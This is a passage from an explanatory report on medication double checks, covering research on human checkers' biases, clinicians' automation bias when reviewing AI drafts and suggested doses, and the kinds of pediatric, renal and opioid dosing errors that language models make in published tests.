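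The researchers counted a drop in performance as social loafing, but they did not measure effort. A newer nurse might also do worse because a colleague is waiting. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, measured effort directly and got a much more encouraging result. Sixty people searched for a rare letter E in blurred images made to resemble mammograms. Some worked alone. The others believed they were the first or second searcher in a team and that their partner would not see their results. Software recorded how long they searched and how much of each image they uncovered.

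The team members searched as long and as thoroughly as the people working alone. Solo searchers found 39.8% of the targets, so two of them should find about 64% if their misses are independent (Cymek gives 64.9%). The teams found 70.9%, although they also raised more false alarms. They beat the prediction because their members happened to do somewhat better individually than the solo searchers, finding 50% and 46% of the targets. Multiplying the members' miss rates gives a predicted team rate of 72.6%, close to what the teams achieved. In this task, then, the two members' misses were nearly independent.

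So a second check doesn't always make people try less hard. But these participants were strangers separated by partitions with nothing else to do, unlike staff on a children's ward. In earlier experiments that Cymek reviews, two people monitored an automated chemical plant at the same time, and each checked it less often than someone working alone. In one of these experiments, the pair together did not make significantly more checks than one person.

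Social loafing is usually worse when nobody can tell who contributed what, and Cymek suggests individual accountability and feedback as remedies. A hospital could record each nurse's answer separately and tell nurses what they missed. This redesign is reasonable, but the ward trials described earlier did not test it.

### Seeing the first answer

The main worry about primed checks is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what you already believe and overlook evidence that doesn't. Patient Safety Solutions also lists "satisficing", in which a checker stops looking once the first few details seem right.

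Cymek tested a form of priming in a second experiment. The second searchers now saw marks that they believed their partner had made but the researchers had scripted. The marks showed every target for the first three-quarters of the images, and the remaining images had no marks. The second searchers spent 7.0 seconds per image, compared with 8.9 for the first searchers and 7.6 for people working alone. After the marks stopped, the second searchers found 34% of the targets and people working alone found 36%, a difference well within chance.

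That is weaker evidence for priming than one might expect. However, the marks in the experiment were never wrong. A nurse who hears "5 units" about a syringe holding 50 has a false answer to overcome, which is different from having no mark to go by. Workload also matters. In an earlier experiment, people did three tasks at once, and those who could see a reliable partner's ratings checked substantially less and found fewer defects. When the researchers hid the partner's ratings, the second person did not cut back. Nurses often do several things at once, so their situation is probably closer to this earlier experiment.

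Sometimes the second nurse doubts the dose but defers to a colleague. Patient Safety Solutions' *What is the Evidence on Double Checks?* (2012) describes interviews in which Gerry Armitage asked healthcare staff why double checks fail. They described deferring to colleagues who had a higher rank or a reputation for doing sums quickly. ISMP adds that some clinicians feel uncomfortable evaluating a colleague's work or asking questions. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite other evidence, is partly the same problem, since computers have an even better reputation for sums. Interviews like these show that deference happens but not how many errors it lets through.

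Redesigning the check can remove the priming. If the second nurse works at another time and place and writes down an answer before seeing the first one, they have no earlier answer in mind to confirm. Hiding who did the first check could also reduce deference, but Patient Safety Solutions notes that so few staff work at one time that the second nurse would usually know anyway.

Training and instructions have often failed to improve checking, as the Sydney hospital's policy showed. In the Canadian chemotherapy simulation, a general reminder to "think critically" had almost no effect. The University of Maryland Medical Center went further and changed its electronic record so that a nurse must obtain a witness before documenting a dose. This guarantees a second name on the record, but the witness may still have heard the first nurse's answer before checking.

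### Interruptions and lack of time

Many checks fail because people don't do them fully. Zhao and colleagues found barriers including frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, having no second nurse available, and a belief that the check isn't needed. Even in a simulation, where these barriers need not apply, participants in *Opioid Room of Horrors* completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check, and only 48% checked the dose.

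It is less clear how much time pressure hurts a check that someone does in full. The staff Armitage interviewed blamed lack of time and unrelated conversation. But being busy made no difference to the pharmacy checkers on whom ISMP's 95% figure is based, perhaps because their check was separate from the original work.

Hospitals could borrow the "sterile cockpit" rule from aviation, which bans unrelated conversation during take-off and landing, or they could require fewer checks. Both changes are sensible, but nobody has yet shown that either raises the share of dosing errors that a second nurse catches.

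### Rare errors are easier to miss

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the **low-prevalence effect**. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 by varying how often a target appeared in a visual search. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half of the trials, 16% when they appeared in a tenth, and 30% when they appeared in a hundredth.

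If a careful source of doses, human or AI, makes a tenth as many errors as a careless one, checkers will catch a smaller share of those errors, but fewer will get through in total. On Wolfe's figures, going from one target in ten trials to one in a hundred reduces misses from 1.6 to 0.3 per 100 trials, about a fivefold drop rather than a tenfold one.

Professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes a study in which researchers slipped known cases into the normal work of a breast-screening practice. With these cases added, about 1% of the images showed cancer, and the radiologists missed a larger share of cancers than in a laboratory test where cancer was common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a bigger difference among people playing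 a search game. They found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They also had far less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain part of the difference.

Other researchers have failed to find the effect or have attributed part of it to other causes. Fleck and Mitroff argued that many of the misses happened because people had got used to pressing the "absent" button and pressed it by mistake. If so, letting people correct their last answer should reduce misses, and in some simple tasks it did. A nurse who reads a label and does a sum is much less likely to make that kind of mistake.

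*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with road hazards, blood cells and unfamiliar faces in which the effect appeared only when researchers told people after each trial whether they had been right. Nurses seldom find out what they missed, so the effect may be weaker for them than for Wolfe's participants. But in an earlier baggage-screening experiment without feedback, the effect still appeared, though it was smaller. None of these tasks involved checking a dose, so nobody knows how far the effect would lower nurses' detection rates on a ward, where serious errors are much rarer than in the simulations.

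According to the research that Caruso and colleagues review, the rarity of a target mostly changes how much evidence people want before they report it, and has much less effect on their ability to tell it from something harmless. Teaching nurses to recognise errors better may therefore not solve the problem. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the misses mainly to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

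Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. The evidence on adding a second searcher conflicts. Wolfe's group found that it did not help, while Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips, in *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, found that it did. Wolfe's pairs worked together, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Cymek's pairs worked separately and found many more targets than single searchers, so working independently may partly explain the different results.

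The best-supported remedy is to make targets less rare by planting some. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a T that appeared in 10% of displays. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added displays with known targets, either mixed in or as a block halfway through, and told the students afterwards whether a target had been there. Airports do something similar by projecting images of fake weapons into passengers' bags. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did no better than having a second person screen the images.

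A hospital could plant errors in orders for imaginary patients, with a safeguard to stop anyone from preparing the drug. It would have to choose the errors carefully, because when Becker and colleagues asked people to look for two different letters, planting one mainly helped them find that one. Nurses who regularly catch planted tenfold overdoses may get better at catching those without getting better at noticing that a toddler's weight is in pounds.

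## How well clinicians catch errors in AI output

A clinician who reviews an AI's draft already has the AI's answer on the screen, so the review is a primed check, much like that of the nurse who hears "5 units" before looking at the syringe. Researchers have tested how well this kind of review works in several experiments, though more often with diagnoses and clinical documents than with doses.

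The main worry is automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) distinguishes commission errors, in which someone follows wrong advice, from omission errors, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. It would be a commission error for a doctor to approve 16.5 mL of paracetamol for the 12 kg child because an AI suggested it, and an omission error to forget to lower a dose for a patient with failing kidneys because no warning appeared.

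*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. This makes the evidence on nurses' primed checks more relevant to AI. But the experiment can't show how much a reviewer would trust an AI after using it for months without noticing a mistake.

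### Errors in real drafts

Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, reports a randomised trial in a children's emergency department. The researchers assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model and then reviewed by a doctor. The final analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

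The drafts contained 22 claims that the child's record did not support, and the doctors removed 18 (82%). The model also expanded 22 abbreviations wrongly, and the doctors corrected only 6 (27%). With so few errors of each kind, the true detection rates could plausibly be from 61% to 93% for unsupported claims and from 13% to 48% for abbreviations. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference is probably real.

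A doctor who has just examined a child can tell that a symptom in the AI draft was never there. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it is a real medical term where one is expected. The expansion also hides the ambiguity. "MS" on a drug chart can mean morphine sulphate or magnesium sulphate, and a reader may stop to ask which, but has no reason to ask if the draft already says "magnesium sulphate".

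The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but 20 of the 44 errors remained in the final documents. A hospital that only counted edits would probably conclude that its doctors were reviewing carefully. Yesil recommends comparing the unedited drafts with the final records, which would show what the reviewers missed as well as what they changed.

The trial's assessors judged none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records to be seriously consequential, but 58 AI-assisted records are too few to rule out a serious error in as many as one record in 20. Discharge summaries also mostly describe past care, while a wrong drug order can harm the patient at the next dose.

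Clinicians in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics let through a larger share of harmful advice. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, report that reviewers looked back at 1,469 consultations in which clinicians had used a language model and found actively harmful recommendations in 115. Of these, 67 appeared in the final notes, so the clinicians kept out 42%. Some of the 67 may have been decisions the clinicians would have made without the model.

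These clinicians did not accept every AI suggestion. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that they changed nothing in response to the AI in 62% of consultations, although the AI may often have had little to add. Some of the changes they did make were clearly useful. For example, a clinician treating a two-year-old with a cold adjusted the dose of cetirizine, an antihistamine, to suit the child's age.

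### Planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. The radiologists also saw a category that they believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

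Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category in more than half of those cases.

The radiologists never read these mammograms without a suggestion, so the study can't separate the harm of wrong suggestions from the benefit of correct ones. Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated and wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The study is therefore good evidence that radiologists can be badly misled, but a poor guide to how often this happens. Real reviewers might take more care because a patient is involved, but their AI would make fewer errors, and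 people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

In a smaller study that did measure unaided performance, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that with the prompts they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. If the same omission errors occur with drug orders, software that warns about some dangerous doses could make doctors worse at noticing the others.

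In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 trainee radiologists read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. Each description came with an AI's estimate of cancer risk, which was either reasonable or deliberately wrong. Early-stage trainees chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was reasonable and 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced trainees' accuracy hardly changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%.

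Surprisingly, advanced trainees resisted wrong advice better than the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study. This may be because the trainees read the findings in words, so anyone who knew what the words implied could see that the estimate didn't fit. The wrong estimates also differed from the reasonable ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. Spotting such an error may be like spotting an order for 75 mL of paracetamol, while judging between neighbouring mammogram categories may be more like spotting an order for 16.5 mL. But there were only ten trainees in each group, so the result needs repeating.

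Sebin and Karaman Sebin also describe a much larger experiment, in which researchers randomly assigned 457 clinicians to different kinds of AI help. Predictions from a systematically biased AI lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

The last of these experiments used a chatbot. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half were offered ordinary recommendations from ChatGPT, while the rest were offered recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. Use was optional, but about 70% of the physicians consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

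The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. This average understates the effect of wrong advice, because three of the six cases in the flawed group came with good advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the flawed group must have scored roughly 23 to 28 points lower on the cases with wrong advice.

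### When the AI suggests a dose

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe doses of fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a series of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor saw some patients with no advice, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with an AI's suggested doses, and some with the AI's doses and a simple explanation.

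The AI's suggestions changed the doctors' prescriptions by an average of 90 mL per hour for fluid and 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute for the vasopressor. The researchers measured the size of each change regardless of direction, so ordinary disagreement between doctors would have produced some of this movement. But both changes were statistically significant, while the changes after doctors saw other doctors' doses were not.

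There is no agreed correct dose for treating sepsis, so the study can't show whether the AI made the doctors' prescriptions better or worse. It does suggest that scepticism about AI does little to reduce its influence. The senior doctors rated their likelihood of using such a system at only 2.16 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the others at 2.55. But doctors' attitudes to AI and years of experience made little difference to how closely their prescriptions followed its suggestions.

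The AI did not save time either. The doctors took about 80 seconds per patient whether or not they had a suggested dose.

### When the AI is right

Most of these experiments were designed to test what happens when the AI is wrong, so they may overstate the case against checked use. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice made a right decision about ten times as likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy well below what the professionals achieved alone.

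The best evidence of a benefit comes from breast screening. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez describes, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers. They did 44% less reading, and cancers found between screening rounds were no more common than under the usual system. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found a precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients with AI prompts and 40.4% without them. Like all such systems, the AI in these trials presumably missed some growths and raised false alarms, but the doctors still did better with it.

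The Kenyan results are mildly favourable as well. The reviewers judged that the AI fully removed an existing risk in 118 consultations, compared with 67 in which a harmful recommendation reached the notes. That comparison is crude because it ignores how serious each risk was. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, clinical officers with AI help had 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days in a trial with 9,691 patients, run after the Kenyan review. Better notes may therefore not have made patients noticeably healthier.

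*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians on difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, now an old model, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access helped the physicians so little. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed good answers that contradicted their first impression.

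Reviewers can also make a good draft worse. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues) compared three kinds of notes at a Korean hospital: notes doctors wrote themselves, AI drafts, and AI drafts that doctors had edited. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports that the doctors' own notes scored 4.03 out of 5 for completeness, the unedited AI drafts 4.34, and the edited drafts 4.23.

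The comparison between a ban and checked use therefore needs another term. The earlier formula for the errors left after review, *a* × (1 − *d*ₐ), counts only the AI errors that reviewers miss. If reviewers also turn a share *s* of the AI's correct answers into wrong ones, the total is

*a* × (1 − *d*ₐ) + (1 − *a*) × *s*.

In the invented hospital from the first section, 2.5% of doses were still wrong after weak review of the AI. If the reviewers also changed one in every 100 correct doses to a wrong one, the total would rise to about 3.5%. When the AI is accurate, most doses are correct before review, so (1 − *a*) is close to 1 and even a small *s* noticeably raises the total.

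The experiments above give some idea of *d*ₐ. The table shows how often people ended up with the right answer when the AI was wrong. Its last row comes from a skin-problem study that Nagendran and colleagues cite.

| Reviewers | What the AI got wrong | Right despite the AI's error |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency doctors | Unsupported additions | 82% |
| Emergency doctors | Expanded abbreviations | 27% |
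| Kenyan clinicians | Harmful recommendations | 42% |
| Radiologists, inexperienced | Mammogram category | 20% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | Mammogram category | 25% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | Mammogram category | 46% |
| Trainee radiologists, early-stage | Cancer risk | 45% |
| Trainee radiologists, advanced | Cancer risk | 89% |
| 50 general practitioners | Skin diagnosis | 10% |

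In the invented hospital, checked use matched a ban only if reviewers caught at least 60% of the AI's errors. Only two of these nine results are above that threshold. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the radiologists because they were wrong about 20% of the time even when the AI's suggestions were correct, so the AI didn't cause all of their mistakes.

Clinicians who miss many of an AI's errors can still make fewer mistakes with it than without it if the AI is rarely wrong. Suppose that clinicians working alone get 25% of decisions wrong, and that with AI they get 10% wrong when its advice is right and 55% wrong when its advice is wrong. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the clinicians get 14.5% of decisions wrong overall. If it is wrong 40% of the time, they get 28% wrong. In this example, the AI reduces clinicians' errors only if it is wrong less than a third of the time.

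These numbers are invented, and a hospital would need its own. It would also need to know how serious the remaining errors are.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps more with screening than with difficult diagnoses because a prompt on a scan points to a spot the doctor can quickly inspect. Checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is a hypothesis, but it fits research cited by Liu and colleagues, in which people deferred to AI more when its answers were harder to verify. A dose given only as "7.5 mL" is more like a diagnosis, since a reviewer has to redo the calculation to check it.

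### Can hospitals make the review better?

Researchers have tested explanations more than any other remedy here, with mostly disappointing results. In the study of 457 clinicians, explanations on the images did not significantly protect people from the biased AI. In the sepsis study, explanations did not measurably increase the AI's influence on doses. Nagendran and colleagues also cite a study of a tool that recommended psychiatric drugs, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations.

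Explanations don't seem to add much to good advice either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Highlighting the parts of the scan that influenced the predictions raised it only to 88.5%, and that further gain could be chance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more positive result, but the researchers tested only correct advice. An explanation that makes people more willing to accept advice will look helpful in such a study even if it doesn't help them reject bad advice.

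An explanation that shows how the AI calculated a dose could be more useful than a highlighted patch on a scan, because it gives the reviewer specific numbers to compare with the record. If the AI displays "26.5 kg × 15 mg/kg" next to the patient's age of two, for example, the reviewer may well question the weight. None of these experiments tested this kind of explanation, so a hospital should measure whether it works before relying on it.

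A more direct remedy is to make clinicians record their own answer before they see the AI's. Liu and colleagues describe DEFT-AI, a teaching method in which trainees state their reasoning before they look at the AI's recommendation. Sánchez also recommends forming a diagnosis first, but says nobody has evaluated how this affects diagnostic performance.

The trial in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* can't show whether it matters if the physician or the AI goes first, because all 50 physicians proposed a plan before they received AI advice. They based their plans on a video of a patient with chest pain, and the researchers randomly varied whether the patient was a white man or a Black woman.

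In the Kenyan clinics, more than half of the harmful recommendations reached the final notes, even though at least some of the clinicians had written their own assessment before the AI commented on it. Someone who has written down the right answer can still be persuaded to change it. Because doses are numbers, software could compare the clinician's 7.5 mL with the AI's 16.5 mL and hold the order until someone explains the difference, without relying on anyone to notice it. This would not help if both had used the same wrong weight.

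Having doctors answer before they see the AI's suggestion may add little time. The sepsis doctors were no faster with a suggested dose. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital, found that doctors who edited AI drafts took longer over referrals and finished discharge summaries about a minute sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

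A hospital could also require anyone who reviews an AI's work to be able to do the task unaided. The radiology experiments give this some support, since more experienced readers were harder to mislead. But even the experts in the mammogram study often followed wrong suggestions, and experience made little difference among the doctors in the sepsis study. None of these studies compared hospitals with and without such a rule.

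Clinicians' unaided skill can also fade. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies without AI before and after their centres introduced it. The share of patients in whom they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared only three months before with three months after, so a change in the patients could explain the drop. If the loss is real, testing unaided skill only at hiring would not be enough. Sánchez proposes repeating such tests regularly, but describes this as a research question because nobody knows how often to test or how large a decline the tests could detect.

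*Training and accountability.* In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians with 20 hours of training were still susceptible to wrong advice. The trial can't show whether training helps, because every physician in it had been trained. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports three suggestions from Dratsch: showing users how probable each AI output is, teaching them how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. The mammogram study did not test any of these. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite work in which withholding some of an AI's recommendations reduced automation bias. A hospital might withhold the recommendations most likely to be wrong, if it can identify them.

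*Planted test errors.* Planting errors has helped people find rare targets in laboratory searches. The experiments in this section used planted errors to measure how well people review AI output, but did not test whether regular practice with them improves that review. Planting errors is also the most direct way for a hospital to measure its own *d*ₐ.

A hospital would need to plant a manageable number of errors. If reviewers catch about half of the errors of a certain kind, roughly 100 are enough to estimate the catch rate to within ten percentage points. With only 22, as with the abbreviations in the emergency department, the estimate could be off by about 20 points. The hospital would have to run a separate test for misplaced decimal points, weights in pounds and any other error that worried it. It would probably have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the AI, since a new model may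 make different mistakes.

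## The dosing errors language models make

Whether reviewers catch a model's dosing errors depends partly on the kind of error. Two tests from the summer of 2024 show how much a model's results depend on its task.

### Full marks in one test, overdoses in another

In *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025) gave 101 nurses and three language models nine pediatric dose calculations. GPT-4o and Claude 3 (the paper also calls it Claude 3.5) got all nine right. The nurses averaged 93% correct. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, got six right.

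One question asked how much dipyrone, a painkiller, to give a 10 kg child at 10 mg/kg from a bottle containing 1.25 g in 5 mL. The child needs 100 mg and each millilitre holds 250 mg, so the answer is 0.4 mL. The question supplied the weight, the dose per kilogram and the concentration, so the model only had to do the arithmetic. Nine questions are also very few, since a model that gets one calculation in ten wrong would still answer all nine correctly about 39% of the time.

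*Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (Suppan, 2025) reports a June 2024 test in which ChatGPT (GPT-4), Microsoft Copilot and Gemini 1.0 were asked for the maximum safe dose of a local anaesthetic in ten invented cases. ChatGPT exceeded the limit in nine cases, on average by a factor of three. Copilot gave nine doses, six of which were too high. Gemini declined to give a dose in most cases, and two of the three doses it gave were too high.

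Both results can be true because Suppan's questions did not supply the rule. The rule that Suppan used for grading takes the lowest of the patient's actual weight, ideal weight and 70 kg. It then cuts the dose by 20% if the patient has one risk factor, such as heart failure or an age of 70 or more, and by 30% if there are two or more. Take an invented patient of 90 kg with an ideal weight of 60 kg and two risk factors, and a drug with a limit of 3 mg/kg:

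Simple rule: 90 × 3 = 270 mg

Full rule: 60 × 3 × 0.7 = 126 mg

Neither line contains an arithmetical mistake, but the first answer is more than twice the second.

The grading rule explains much of ChatGPT's poor result. When Suppan graded the answers by actual weight alone, which is closer to what most anaesthetists do, the share of overdoses fell from 90% to 40%. The stricter limits came from an app that Suppan's group had developed, so calling nine in ten answers unsafe is harsh, although 40% is still far too many.

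GPT-4o also fell short of its perfect score on a broader task. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*, published in December 2025, tested four models on finding errors in 60 children's prescriptions, including wrong drugs as well as wrong doses. GPT-4o judged 76.7% of the prescriptions correctly in English. The four models, which included GPT-5, ranged in accuracy from 53.3% to 93.3%.

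### Is it safe to take another dose?

In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on DoseBench, a set of 230 questions, mostly from Reddit, about paracetamol and ibuprofen for adults. The product labels determined whether the right answer was "yes", "no" or "not enough information". Overall accuracy ranged from 44.8% to 62.2%, while answering "no" every time would have scored 49.6%.

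Accuracy hides the most important difference, which is how often a model approves a dose that the label prohibits. OpenAI's three models answered the 114 questions about prohibited doses as follows:

| Model | Refused | Approved | Unclear or no majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 48% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 48% | 15% | 37% |

The newer models approved far fewer prohibited doses, which makes them safer, but they were no better at recognising that a dose broke the rules. Instead, they more often answered that they couldn't tell.

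Prompting reduced some errors but increased others. A reminder to check the strength, timing and missing information cut GPT-5.6-terra's false approvals from 14.9% to 5.3%, but its accuracy fell from 54.8% to 42.6%. With the same reminder, GPT-5.4-mini approved no prohibited doses, but its accuracy was 30.9%, lower than if it had answered "yes" to every question. Supplying the label's dosing rules raised the accuracy of all eight models but made six of them worse at identifying questions that lacked information, perhaps because a page of rules makes a question look answerable.

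Kousar and colleagues ran the two newer OpenAI models with reasoning switched off and asked for an explanation of one or two sentences, which made the test harder. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which can work through a problem before answering and would probably do better.

### Kidneys and opioids

Many drugs leave the body through the kidneys, so a patient whose kidneys work poorly may need a smaller dose. Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche studied these adjustments in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (2026). In October 2024, they gave the medication lists of 100 elderly patients in Germany to GPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Scite, an AI search tool for research papers. They scored 1,600 answers for correctness, completeness and references.

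ChatGPT, Copilot and Scite scored lower as kidney function worsened, so they did worst with the patients who most needed a dose adjustment. The correlations were modest, between −0.22 and −0.36, and only eight patients had severely reduced function. The prompts left out body weight and the reason each drug was prescribed, which a pharmacist would want to know.

Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, set a much harder task between July and September 2025. They asked the free versions of six chatbots for antibiotic doses for three invented patients with acute kidney injury, two of them children on continuous dialysis. The answers matched the dose that the researchers had agreed on from the literature this often:

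| Chatbot | Match with the literature |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94% |
| Copilot, Claude, Perplexity | 69% each |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% |

Experts often recommend a range of doses for such patients, so some of the mismatches may be defensible. Giving different answers to the same question is harder to defend. When one investigator put each case to ChatGPT three times, the highest daily dose was on average nearly six times the lowest, compared with one and a half times for OpenEvidence.

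Barbonus and colleagues, by contrast, called their chatbots' answers highly reproducible. But they compared overall quality scores eight days apart, and an average score can stay the same while individual doses change.

The rule for opioid conversion is itself uncertain, and better arithmetic can't solve that. To switch a patient from one opioid to another, a doctor looks up the equivalent dose in a table. According to *Beyond the Ladder*, a guide to treating acute pain, doctors then commonly cut that dose by 25–50%, because tolerance to the first drug doesn't fully carry over to the second. If the table gives 120 mg a day, the patient should start on 60 to 90 mg. Anyone who skips the reduction gives 1.3 to 2 times the dose they should.

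Small models often get dosing calculations wrong when they aren't given the formula. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models wrote a short program for each calculation and a computer ran it, so the arithmetic could not go wrong. Phi-3.5-mini wrote a correct program for converting opioids to morphine equivalents in 64 runs when it had the formula and the list of values it needed, but it failed in 59 of those 64 without them. Without the formula, Qwen2.5-7B failed in 95 of 100 steroid conversions that it had got right with it. These results show that a model can fail solely because it gets the rule wrong, though they are some of the paper's worst, and both models are far weaker than the chatbots people use now.

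Doctors do not set a very high standard on this task. In *Barriers to Safe Opioid Prescribing in Al-Ahsa Hospitals*, an interview study in Saudi Arabia, a pharmacist recalled asking three doctors to convert the same patch to oral morphine and getting three different answers. Staff used different tables from textbooks, apps and memory. Language models presumably learned from many of the same conflicting tables.

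### Searching the literature helps, up to a point

OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature before it answers, did best in the kidney test and cited only real sources. But it gave the dangerously high dose of a heart medicine that Bergsbaken and colleagues reported. In the same study, it answered a question about managing a miscarriage by summarising research that did not apply, according to the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy. *Article of Interest* (2026), a medical librarians' blog post, notes that earlier research had largely overlooked such errors in summarising sources.

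These findings are consistent with each other. The Wisconsin researchers tested OpenEvidence with specific queries, which is a good way to find errors but a poor way to estimate how often they occur. OpenEvidence may well be right more often than a general chatbot and still sometimes be dangerously wrong. A reviewer who clicks on a citation and finds a real paper has confirmed only that the paper exists. The paper may concern different patients or a different use of the drug.

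Doximity's October 2026 comparison, which Hughes reported, is a vendor's own study and still needs independent confirmation. In *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems*, Landi (2026) describes reliability as a major part of how the company competes and the dose checker as one of its new products. The errors the comparison found in other models are probably real, though, since independent researchers have found plenty of dosing errors too.

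### Four types of error

*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) traces models' mistakes in medical calculations to extracting the patient's details, selecting the rule and doing the arithmetic. Dosing needs a fourth category, for questions that can't be answered from the information given.

*Wrong arithmetic* means the model uses the right numbers and the right rule but miscalculates. In one of Hambrick and colleagues' cases, Claude recommended 320–400 mg of an antibiotic a day for a 10 kg child and stated that this was 13–17 mg/kg an hour, when it is actually 1.3–1.7 mg/kg an hour. These errors are becoming less common. Llama 3 8B got a third of Levin's questions wrong in 2024, while the larger models from the same summer got none wrong. A hospital can prevent most of the remaining errors by using a calculator for the arithmetic.

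*Wrong input* means that the model uses false information about the patient or overlooks correct information in the record. *RxEval* (2026) describes a drug-selection test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a drug that the patient was allergic to in 67 cases, although the record listed the allergy. When the researchers repeated the allergy list at the end of the prompt, the model avoided the listed drugs in 58 of those cases. It could evidently identify which drugs to avoid but had missed the allergy in a long record. The newer Gemini 3 Flash made the same kind of mistake in 70 cases, which was no improvement. A weight recorded in the wrong unit is also a wrong input, even if the model reads the record correctly.

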